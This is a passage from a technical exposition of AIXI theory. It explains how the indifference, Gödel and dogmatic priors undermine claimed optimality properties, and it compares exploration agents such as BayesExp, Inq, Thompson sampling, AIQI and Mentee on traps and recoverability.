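Leike and Hutter call this second construction the indifference prior. For an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, it gives all policies the same value.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary universal machine U takes a program and the agent's actions, and outputs observations and rewards. A modified machine U′ reads the first m bits of its program as a string s and passes the rest of the program to U. It also takes the exclusive-or of each of the agent's first m actions with the matching bit of s before passing the result to U, so a bit of 1 swaps the action for the other one and a bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. Actions after step m reach U unchanged.

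For example, suppose m = 1 and, under the original prior, action 0 brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 brings it with probability 0.9.

| First program bit | Agent's action | Action that U receives | Probability of reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The prior comes from feeding U′ fair coin tosses, so the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each action therefore brings the reward with probability (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. An agent with the original prior would choose action 1, but an agent with the new prior has no reason to prefer either action.

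For a general m, the same averaging gives

ξ′(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = 2^(−m) Σ ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ b₁…bₘ),

where the sum runs over all 2^m strings b of m actions. The agent's own actions a don't appear on the right-hand side, so they have no effect on what the agent expects to observe or receive. All policies tie, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on its rule for breaking ties. If the rule picks the action with the lowest number, the agent takes action 0 for its whole life. With more than two actions, we can number them and replace exclusive-or with addition that wraps around after the last number.

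Experience doesn't break the tie, because each action has its own random bit, and earlier bits are no evidence about later ones. Suppose m is 459 and the agent has become certain that U received its first 400 actions unchanged. The probability of the string of 459 zeros, which never swaps an action, has then risen from 2^(−459) to 2^(−59). But the agent still assigns a probability of 1/2 to a swap at step 401.

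Leike and Hutter consider U′ unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Running U on U′ takes m extra bits, or 459 in this example, whereas the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needed only 7. They compare this with a predictor whose shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits. The bound on that predictor's errors allows an error at each of the first m steps.

The machine U′ also depends on m. If we keep U′ and extend the agent's lifetime, the policies no longer all tie, because U receives the later actions unchanged. But the first m actions still make no difference, because the mixture averages over them whatever happens afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and m = 459, the first m steps account for 99 per cent of the total discount.

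### A prior that blocks every proof

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter's 2005 book also describes a computable variant, AIXItl, where t and l are limits on computing time and program length. AIXItl chooses among programs that output, at every step, an action and a claim about how much value their policy will achieve from then on. A program passes verification if there is a proof that its claims never exceed the policy's true value under ξ.

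Before it acts, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps each program of at most l bits that one of these proofs verifies. At every step, it runs each kept program for at most t steps of computation and takes the action of the program that outputs the highest value estimate.

Leike constructed a universal machine on which AIXItl can't verify any program. He called the resulting prior the Gödel prior, after Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Let q be a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. At the agent's kth step, the new machine U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a claimed value of 2. Otherwise, it does what U would do.

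If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, and U′ gives the same output as U on every input. But Peano arithmetic can prove that if q did halt, every program would at some point report a value of 2, although no value exceeds 1, and so would fail verification. A proof that some program passes would therefore also prove that q never halts, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl keeps no programs and has no action to take. Allowing longer proofs, longer programs or more computing time doesn't help.

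U and U′ agree on every input, so they give every hypothesis the same weight, and the ideal AIXI behaves identically with either. The machines differ only in what a formal system can prove about them, so this isn't a bad prior in the same sense as the others. A stronger formal system could prove that this particular q never halts, but Leike notes that the same construction works against any system that can't prove its own consistency.

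Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated, because a program can approximate a nearly optimal version of AIXI directly and get closer the longer it runs. Such a program doesn't rely on proofs, so the Gödel prior doesn't affect it. But it approximates AIXI for whatever prior we give it, so if that prior is dogmatic, the agent follows the dogma more reliably as the approximation improves.

### Intelligence as value in a mixture

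In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence. They had collected definitions from many academic fields and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The measure takes a policy's value in each environment from the first step onwards, and averages these values using the prior weights:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν) V_ν(π) = V_ξ(π).

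Legg and Hutter's measure scores a policy by summing its values across environments with weights 2^(−K(ν)), so simple environments count most. This sum equals the policy's value in the mixture ξ, which AIXI maximises. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, as long as the agent and the measure use the same prior. An agent that minimises expected reward under ξ has the lowest possible score. No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0.

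In 2002 Hutter also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on a weighted average over all environments. Leike shows that a policy has this property exactly when it has the highest Legg-Hutter score. AIXI's balanced Pareto optimality and its top Legg-Hutter score both restate that AIXI maximises value in its own mixture, so they are not independent evidence in its favour.

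*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. The dependence on the machine is a further problem even for someone who accepts Occam's razor, because the machine determines which environments count as simple.

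### Changing the score by changing the machine

A single environment can dominate the measure. Leike and Hutter describe one in which the first action decides everything. Action α leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and action β leads to hell. Call this environment ν, and let

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ.

ξ′ is a universal mixture because ξ gives every environment a positive weight. A deterministic policy scores above 0.999 under ξ′ if its first action is α, even if it does nothing useful afterwards, and below 0.001 if its first action is β, even if it would do very well in every other environment. Only a policy that chooses its first action at random can score between these two numbers.

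The same construction works against any particular AIXI. For an AIXI with prior ξ, we can build an environment in which its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If a new prior gives this environment weight 1 − ε and ξ weight ε, AIXI scores at most ε under the new prior, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, AIXI is nearly the worst agent on this measure, and an agent that acts at random after a different first action is nearly the best. An interpreter of only about 10 bits is enough to run the original machine on the one that defines this measure.

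We can instead keep the measure and change AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter's proof starts from the policy that minimises expected reward under ξ. No program can compute this policy, but a program can store the policy's actions for the first 459 steps in a table and repeat one fixed action afterwards. With γ = 0.99, this program scores within 0.01 of the minimum. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI's value differ from the program's by less than 0.01 in every environment, and therefore in the mixture ξ. This AIXI is optimal for its own prior but scores within 0.02 of the lowest possible score under ξ.

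The third result is that any computable policy scores within ε of the best under some universal mixture. The proof again uses the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI scores highest and the chosen policy scores within ε of AIXI. A policy that always does nothing is therefore among the most intelligent for some choice of universal machine.

The heaven-or-hell environment gives a shorter proof. If the policy's first action leads to heaven and the environment has weight 0.999, the policy scores above 0.999. No policy can reach 1, so none beats it by more than 0.001. This proof holds for any deterministic policy, computable or not, but it depends only on the first action. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, rewards the policy for its action at every step that matters to the score.

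Legg and Joel Veness suggested calibrating the measure with a symmetric prior, so that a policy acting uniformly at random scores 1/2. Fixing the random policy's score doesn't exclude the examples above. With two actions, the random policy goes to heaven half the time, so it scores 1/2 in the heaven-or-hell environment. If it also scores 1/2 under ξ, it scores 1/2 under ξ′.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

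Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property whose definition doesn't involve the weights. One policy dominates another if it has at least as high a value in every environment of a class and a higher value in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. AIXI is Pareto optimal because every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that dominated AIXI would have a higher value in the mixture, which is impossible.

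In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality can rule out bad policies. Suppose the class contains only two environments, each with the same two arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second always gives 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. Always pulling the first arm then dominates always pulling the second.

But Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose some policy π̃ dominated a policy π. Then the two must choose different actions after some history h that both can produce, with some of the discount remaining at that point. Otherwise they would have the same value in every environment. Let h contain k − 1 steps, and define an environment μ as follows.

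1. For the first k − 1 steps, μ returns exactly the observations and rewards recorded in h.
2. If the agent's action at step k is the one π takes after h, μ gives reward 1 forever.
3. If the agent takes any other action at step k, μ gives reward 0 forever.

Both policies collect the same rewards before step k. From then on, π receives 1 at every step and π̃ receives 0. With geometric discounting, π's value in μ is higher by γ^(k−1), so π̃ doesn't dominate π. With γ = 0.99, the difference is about 0.98 if the policies diverge at step 3 and about 0.01 if they diverge at step 460. Either difference rules out dominance, because a dominating policy can't be worse in any environment.

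The environment μ is computable even if π isn't, because the program for μ needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", since each policy has its own set of them that favour it over other policies. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose their actions at random. If π takes some action with higher probability than π̃ does, an environment that rewards this action favours π.

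Restricting the class to environments with finitely many states doesn't help if the agent may be unable to observe which state it is in, because the environment μ needs only finitely many states to replay the history and then lead to heaven or hell. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always does nothing.

Leike and Hutter point out that Hutter's self-optimising theorem, which seems to set a more demanding standard, doesn't apply to AIXI's class. Under the theorem, if some policy can approach the best possible value in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal agent does so too. No policy can do this in AIXI's class. The heaven-or-hell environment and its mirror image, in which α leads to hell and β to heaven, show why. If we judge an agent by its average reward over an ever longer life, a first action that is perfect in one is disastrous in the other.

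### What average-case optimality is good for

AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior. That result can be very useful if there are good reasons to accept the prior.

Suppose an agent plays a machine drawn at random from a hundred, with γ = 0.9. Each machine has the two arms from the earlier example, where the safe arm always gives 0.5 and the other always gives 1 or always gives 0. If the other arm is good on 5 machines, an agent with p = 0.05 never tries it and gets an average value of 0.5. Trying it first would give an average value of 0.4775. No policy has a higher average over the hundred machines than the agent's, even though the agent gets 0.5 on the 5 good machines, where it could have got 1.

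If the other arm is good on 50 machines, trying it yields 0.725 on average. The agent with p = 0.05 still never tries it and gets 0.5. The agent is optimal for its prior in both cases, but the prior matches how often good machines occur only in the first case. A universal prior over all computable environments has no such frequencies to match, unless something draws environments at random from a known distribution.

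A policy that is optimal for one prior is also nearly optimal for any prior close to it. Suppose that the weights of two priors each add up to 1, and that moving a total weight of δ between hypotheses turns one prior into the other. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the policy that is optimal for the first prior falls short of the best value under the second by at most 2δ.

But replacing one universal machine with another can move almost all of the weight. The dogmatic machine with the 7-bit interpreter leaves the old mixture only 1/128 of the weight. A predictor loses little from this, because log loss depends on the logarithm of the weight. An agent, however, compares policies by a weighted average of their values, and a factor of 128 in the weights can reverse almost any ranking. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

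### How recent papers describe AIXI

Some papers published since these results still overstate AIXI's optimality. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in the true environment if that environment has nonzero prior probability. Orseau's theorem contradicts this, because AIXI gives a positive weight to the environment in which it fails. Hayashi and Takahashi also describe a universal agent as one that can, given enough time, match or surpass any other policy in all computable environments, and say that AIXI achieves this in theory. Their statement that AIXI has the maximal Legg-Hutter score is correct if the score uses AIXI's own prior.

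*Quantum AIXI* (2025) calls AIXI Pareto-optimal and self-optimising in the sense of Hutter's work, without qualification. In AIXI's class of environments, every policy is Pareto-optimal and no policy is self-optimising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also attributes both properties to AIXI and calls it a theoretical gold standard, but then qualifies this by citing the dogmatic prior. A footnote adds that Solomonoff's own prior, with its weights of 2^(−K), is dogmatic for some choices of reference machine, so using the standard formula for the weights doesn't rule out bad priors.

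The 2026 papers vary in the same way. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) introduces universal AI through an agent "performing optimally across all computable environments", which is true only if "across" means a weighted average. Kim and Lee avoid the ambiguity by calling AIXI Bayes-optimal with respect to its prior. They add that if ε is below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can eventually stay within ε of the best value in every environment.

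*From AGI to ASI* also says that AIXI is optimal for the class of all computable environments, but later clarifies that this means optimal on a weighted average. It describes the universal prior that supplies the weights as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary. The motivation supports a preference for simple environments, but not a particular choice of the machine that defines simplicity. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that this choice may matter in practice, and suggests training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

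Such data could correct a bad prior if they show the results of actions the agent would avoid, and if the agent expects the same results from its own actions. An agent with a dogmatic prior could watch others break the rule without punishment and still expect hell if it broke the rule itself.

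## Exploration as a remedy, and its cost

The effect of a dogmatic prior lasts only while the agent acts on it, so one remedy is to make the agent sometimes take actions that look bad under its own beliefs. Researchers have designed several such agents and proved that they approach the best possible value in every environment of a large class. The true environment must have positive prior weight, but for most of these agents that weight can be arbitrarily small. The drawback is that such an agent will test real traps as well as the ones it wrongly believes in.

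### What exploration can and can't guarantee

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, whichever computable discount is used.

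Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 downs cuts the agent's value at the start of the run to at most 0.374. A strongly optimal policy can therefore begin such a run only finitely often, so there is some step T after which it never does. A second environment differs only from T onwards, when the 29th down in a row and every further down in the same run give a reward of 1. The agent never plays 29 downs in a row after T, so it receives at most 1/2 per step, although playing down from then on would have a value of about 0.755.

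A policy can meet the weak standard with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's policy keeps a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At step n, it also has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of about log n steps in which it chooses actions at random. It starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps, none much longer than 14 steps, and the fraction of steps it spends exploring tends to zero.

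This guarantee can be extremely slow to take effect. The proof requires exploration bursts that cover the agent's effective horizon, which is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. With natural logarithms, the first burst of that length comes after about 10^199 steps.

An agent that is too far-sighted cannot meet even the weak standard. With the discount 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and an environment can require a run of actions from step t to step 2t before it gives a reward. An agent that stopped trying such runs would miss the reward, but one that tried them infinitely often would have spent half its life so far exploring each time it finished a run, so its average gap would never shrink to zero.

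Random exploration offers a way around the result on strong optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often. Its expected loss from exploring shrinks to zero because exploration becomes less and less likely.

### Exploring for information

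The three-hypothesis example of a dogmatic prior is a convenient test for these agents. The left arm gives a reward of 0.5. The prior assigns weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that the right arm leads to hell, 0.005 to the hypothesis that it harmlessly gives a reward of 0, and 0.005 to the hypothesis that it always gives a reward of 1. Suppose the last hypothesis is true.

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. Before each decision, the agent calculates the most information it could expect to gain over one effective horizon. Information gain is the relative entropy between the agent's weights after and before the new observations. If the expected gain is above a threshold, which shrinks towards zero over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it maximises expected reward.

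In the example, one pull of the right arm has an expected information gain of about 0.045 bits. Returning to the left arm afterwards would show whether the agent was in hell, which brings the total to 0.091 bits. This total stays the same while the agent pulls the left arm, because the agent's weights don't change. With a threshold of 1/t, BayesExp starts exploring at step 12 and finds that the right arm gives a reward of 1. It explores despite the risk of hell because it ignores reward when deciding whether to explore.

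BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for stochastic environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Its bursts of exploration become rarer because the agent can't expect to gain more information in total than the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. This argument requires finite entropy.

The agent in the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues is called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". It explores for information too, but it decides at random and can change its mind at every step. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each being the plan that it expects to be most informative over m steps. At each step it follows a given expedition of length m with a probability equal to the smaller of

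1/(m²(m+1)) and η × (expected information gain),

where η is a constant. An expedition may have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, so there are up to m of them for each length. The caps then add up to 1/(m(m+1)) for length m, and to 1 over all lengths. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

With η = 1 and information measured in bits, one-step and two-step expeditions alone give Inq a probability of about 0.13 of pulling the right arm at each step of the example, so it tries the arm within about eight steps on average.

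Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon stays bounded. Nobody had known whether any policy could achieve this. Because Inq follows every expedition with some probability, what it learns about its own behaviour includes the results of exploring, and on-policy convergence then covers every course of action. The probability of exploring shrinks to zero as the remaining information runs out. To make the prior's entropy finite, Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) instead of 2^(−K(ν)).

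Inq never commits to a whole expedition, because its value would then drop sharply every time it started a long one. As a result, it rarely completes long expeditions. For m = 10, the probability of choosing a given expedition at any step is capped at 1/1100, so the probability of choosing the same one ten times in a row is below 10^(−30). If reaching a reward takes ten steps that neither shorter expeditions nor reward-seeking would lead to, the theorem still applies, but finding the reward would take too long to be practical.

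### Thompson sampling on a dogmatic prior

Thompson sampling is older and simpler. William Thompson proposed it for bandits in 1933, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved results about a version for any countable class of environments. The agent repeats these steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
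2. Act optimally for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

In the example, 99.5 per cent of draws lead the agent to pull the left arm. The other 0.5 per cent select the hypothesis that the right arm pays 1. Pulling the left arm doesn't change the weights, so every draw has the same 1 in 200 chance of sending the agent to the right arm, and eventually one does. The first reward of 1 eliminates the other two hypotheses. If the agent follows each draw for 459 steps, it pulls the left arm for about 91,000 steps on average before switching permanently to the right arm.

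The same thing happens with a full universal prior. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the punishing environment keeps a weight of 0.990 while the agent follows π, and about one draw in 101 comes from the hypotheses in the old mixture. The true environment is one of them, and with probability 1 its weight doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the policy that is best in it. If that policy departs from π, the first reward after the departure rules out the punishing environment.

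Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of the class, as long as all the prior weights are positive. This means that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero. A hypothesis that falsely predicts a better policy may survive for a long time, but when the agent draws it, the agent tries that policy and discovers the error. A hypothesis that falsely predicts hell stops determining the agent's actions when the agent draws another that doesn't.

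Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows each sampled hypothesis for a while before drawing another. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, the agent gets a reward of 1/2 for staying put. It can also take a detour, which starts with an unrewarded step and may lead to a better reward from some unknown date onward. The better reward never becomes available, but the agent can't rule out every later date, so it starts the detour infinitely often. Each time, after the first step, its value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best possible, which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9.

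Aslanides et al. and Cohen et al. describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike et al. left open whether it is in 2016, and explained that optimality in mean and weak optimality don't imply each other.

A low prior weight delays Thompson sampling far more than it delays a predictor. If the true hypothesis has weight p and is the only one under which the right action is optimal, the agent needs about 1/p draws to find it. For p = 2^(−20), that is about a million draws, or 480 million steps at 459 steps each. A predictor with the same prior loses at most 20 bits. In 2016 Liu and Li proved that, in a simple class of bandits, worst-case regret after T steps grows like √(T/p) for small p. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Making p a hundred times smaller therefore makes the worst-case regret ten times larger, though the average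 loss per step still shrinks to zero.

We can also make the delay as long as we like. Leike and colleagues note that the class of all lower semicomputable environments contains the mixture ξ, so a prior can put nearly all its weight on ξ as a single hypothesis. Thompson sampling then behaves like AIXI most of the time. If the mixture is dogmatic, the agent follows the dogma until it samples a different hypothesis, which it rarely does.

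### Optimism and random actions

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proved in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that such agents are asymptotically optimal in any finite or compact class of environments. In a finite class, their agent eventually acts optimally at every step.

An optimistic agent escapes a bad prior by ignoring the weights. In the three-hypothesis example, it pulls the right arm at the first step, and would do so even if the favourable hypothesis had a weight of one in a billion. In a finite deterministic class, each disappointment eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the agent can be disappointed only finitely many times. But in the class of all computable environments, for any history and any next action, some hypothesis predicts reward 1 forever after. Every action then looks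 equally good to the agent, so optimism gives it no basis for choosing.

An even simpler approach is to take a random action now and then. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, warn that this can fail in general environments if the rate of exploration falls too fast. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, but can discover something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole life, it explores at one of these steps on average, and there is a 29 per cent chance that it explores at none of them.

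Kim and Lee use a fixed exploration rate in AIQI, an agent they introduced in February 2026. AIQI is "model-free", meaning it directly predicts its own future reward after each possible action, while AIXI and the other agents described so far predict what the environment will do. AIQI makes its predictions with a Bayesian mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability τ it chooses uniformly among all actions.

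The reward over the next H steps isn't known until those steps are over. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into its history only at intervals of N steps, where N is at least H, and keeps N predictors, one for each position in the cycle. Each predictor learns only from returns that are already complete.

Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible. The gap doesn't vanish, because the random actions never stop. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their conditions require a τ of at most 0.0001 and predictions that extend 917 steps ahead. With two actions, such an agent takes each action at random at most once every 20,000 steps on average.

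The theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that each mixture includes the true distribution of AIQI's own returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixtures, so the assumption is circular, and a class of ordinary computable predictors may not satisfy it. Kim and Lee resolve the circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. AIQI also isn't guaranteed to learn the best policy from a history produced by another policy, because it comes to predict what each action would earn if that other policy chose all the later actions.

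| Agent | Guarantee | First pull of the right arm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | None of these | Never |
| BayesExp, threshold 1/t | Weak | Step 12 |
| Inq, η = 1 | Strong, with a bounded horizon | Within about 8 steps on average |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | After about 91,000 steps on average |
| Optimist | Optimal in the end, for finite classes | Step 1 |
| AIQI, τ = 0.0001 | Strong, up to ε | Within 20,000 steps on average |

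### A comparison in gridworlds

Aslanides and colleagues compared approximate versions of some of these agents in the 10 by 10 mazes described earlier, averaging the results over 50 runs for each agent. One tile offers the reward, and the agent loses 10 points when it bumps into a wall. The agent perceives only whether there are walls next to it, so it can recognise the reward tile only by receiving the reward. In the basic version, it knows the layout of the maze and gives equal weight to 100 hypotheses, one for each tile where the reward might be.

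Thompson sampling collected less reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, and its results varied more from run to run. Each draw sends it to one tile, where it waits until the end of its 6-step planning horizon, so it can test only about 33 tiles in 200 steps. If the tile is more than 6 steps away, the planner can't find a route to it. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving because each visit without a reward shifts weight to unvisited tiles. The gap narrowed when each agent had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10, because Thompson sampling plans for one environment at a time, which takes less computation than planning for a hundred.

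Leike and colleagues describe a bandit problem where Thompson sampling loses far more than the Bayes-optimal agent. There are 100 equally likely bandits, each with 101 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.999, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses 0.1 in total. Thompson sampling, if it resamples at every step, tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one and loses about 50.

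The Bayes-optimal agent, as usual, explored too little in the mazes. It largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and in a larger 20-by-20 maze it settled on a poor reward tile and never found a better one. An agent that sought only information, as BayesExp does in its bursts, found the reward tile early in one run and later ignored it. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze.

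The designer's definition of curiosity also matters. Two other agents sought observations to which their models assigned low probability, which made them prone to getting "hooked on noise". Such an agent can stay forever at a tile that emits random signals, whereas an agent that seeks information stops seeking the signals once they no longer change its weights.

These mazes contain no traps, and the agents started with equal weights on all hypotheses, so the experiments show how much exploration reduces performance when the prior is reasonable. They don't test whether an agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring.

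### Real traps

Suppose the dogmatic prior's weights in the three-hypothesis example had been exactly right instead of wrong, and an agent plays in 1,000 worlds. Pulling the right arm leads to hell in 990 of them, harmlessly pays 0 in 5, and pays 1 in 5. The Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.5 per step in every world. Thompson sampling eventually pulls the right arm in all of them. It then gets 1 per step in the five worlds where the arm pays 1, soon returns to 0.5 in the five where the arm harmlessly pays 0, and gets 0 forever in the other 990. Its long-run average across the 1,000 worlds is 0.0075 per step.

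Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal in all 1,000 worlds, because asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for having entered hell. Leike and colleagues advise taking it "with a grain of salt" for this reason. They add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain hidden treasure.

Cohen and colleagues formalised this worry as a theorem in 2020. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment that meets one condition, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps getting into recognisable situations where some fixed computable course of action would, with at least some fixed probability, cause the event within a fixed number of steps.

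The proof depends on a lemma that the agent must "try everything" infinitely often. As in Orseau's proof, an agent that gave up some course of action would fail in an environment that later rewards it. But if each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The condition, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1. An agent that receives almost the highest possible reward would have little reason to keep exploring, because nothing could be much better. They add that their results hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

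Under the theorem, the agent may instead survive because it can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself, but they think it fits an agent in the physical world, where even a person with a pen has the means of self-harm. The theorem is therefore a concern only in environments where an agent with useful abilities also keeps getting opportunities to do irreversible damage.

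No choice of prior weights avoids this result, because it follows from what asymptotic optimality demands in a class that excludes no computable environment.

### When mistakes can be undone

The conflict disappears if the environment has no traps. In an ergodic Markov decision process, simple methods such as Thompson sampling or occasional random actions are enough for asymptotic optimality. Even a Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal there under the conditions described earlier, which include a growing horizon.

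Leike and colleagues use a broader condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one, while another follows the optimal policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. If undoing a mistake always takes 10 steps without reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses almost 10 per cent of its remaining value each time, however old it is. With the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000, so losing 10 steps takes away a smaller and smaller share of the remaining value. The horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, however, and falls from 9 per cent of it to less than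 1 per cent.

For recoverable environments and discounts of this type, Leike and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret. Regret here is the difference in total undiscounted reward between the agent and the best policy for the same number of steps, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret includes the reward that an agent loses by falling into a trap.

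Leike shows that, without recoverability, regret can grow linearly even for an agent that knows the true environment and maximises discounted reward. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 forever and ten steps of reward 1 followed by hell, where the reward is 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, the second option has a normalised value of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the agent takes it. After those ten steps, it permanently receives 0.5 less per step than it would have under the first option. This regret comes from discounting, since the agent already knew the environment.

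Cohen and colleagues doubt that assuming ergodicity is a good way to prepare for the real world. A method designed for one kind of noise may do only slightly worse with another, but a method that relies on every mistake being reversible may fail catastrophically when one isn't.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor, who may know where the traps are, sometimes chooses the agent's actions. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's performance in the limit is at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal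 agents.

A mentor can refute a dogma that the agent would never test. In the three-hypothesis example, the mentor only has to pull the right arm once. Each of the agent's hypotheses makes the same prediction whether the agent or the mentor pulls the arm, so the reward of 1 eliminates the threat.

Mentee is guaranteed only to do as well as the mentor. If the mentor always pulls the left arm, Mentee may do the same forever, however good the right arm is.

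A supervised phase of fixed length, after which the agent acts alone, gives weaker protection. Ordinary hypotheses about the right arm still apply after supervision ends. But a universal class also contains environments in which disobeying leads to hell only after the handover. Nothing that happens under supervision counts against these environments, so a prior that gives them enough weight can keep the agent obedient once it acts alone.

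## Whether some universal priors are better than others

The remedies so far change how an agent acts but not its prior. We could instead keep the Bayes-optimal agent and rule out bad priors. The dogmatic and indifference priors look contrived, but to exclude them we need a definition of "contrived" that doesn't depend on a universal Turing machine we have already chosen to trust. In 2015, Leike and Hutter called the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight.

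### Letting machines rank each other

In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to define natural machines using only the relations between machines. He proposed that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate. Suppose we feed coin tosses to a universal machine U until they happen to form an interpreter for another universal machine V. From then on U behaves as V, and further tosses may make V imitate a third machine. This gives a random walk among machines. A given interpreter of l bits appears with probability 2^(−l), so the walk rarely reaches machines that need long interpreters.

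If there are finitely many machines and each can imitate every other, the walk spends a fixed share of its time at each one in the long run, wherever it starts. These shares are the walk's stationary distribution. For example, suppose machines A and B imitate each other with 2-bit interpreters, each needs 10 bits to imitate a third machine C, and C needs 4 bits to imitate either of them. At each step, the walk moves to another machine with the probability corresponding to the interpreter's length, and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, it spends 49.6 per cent of its time at A, 49.6 per cent at B and 0.8 per cent at C.

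Müller proved that there is no stationary distribution over all universal machines. Such a distribution would have determined how much weight to give each machine, without anyone having to choose a machine.

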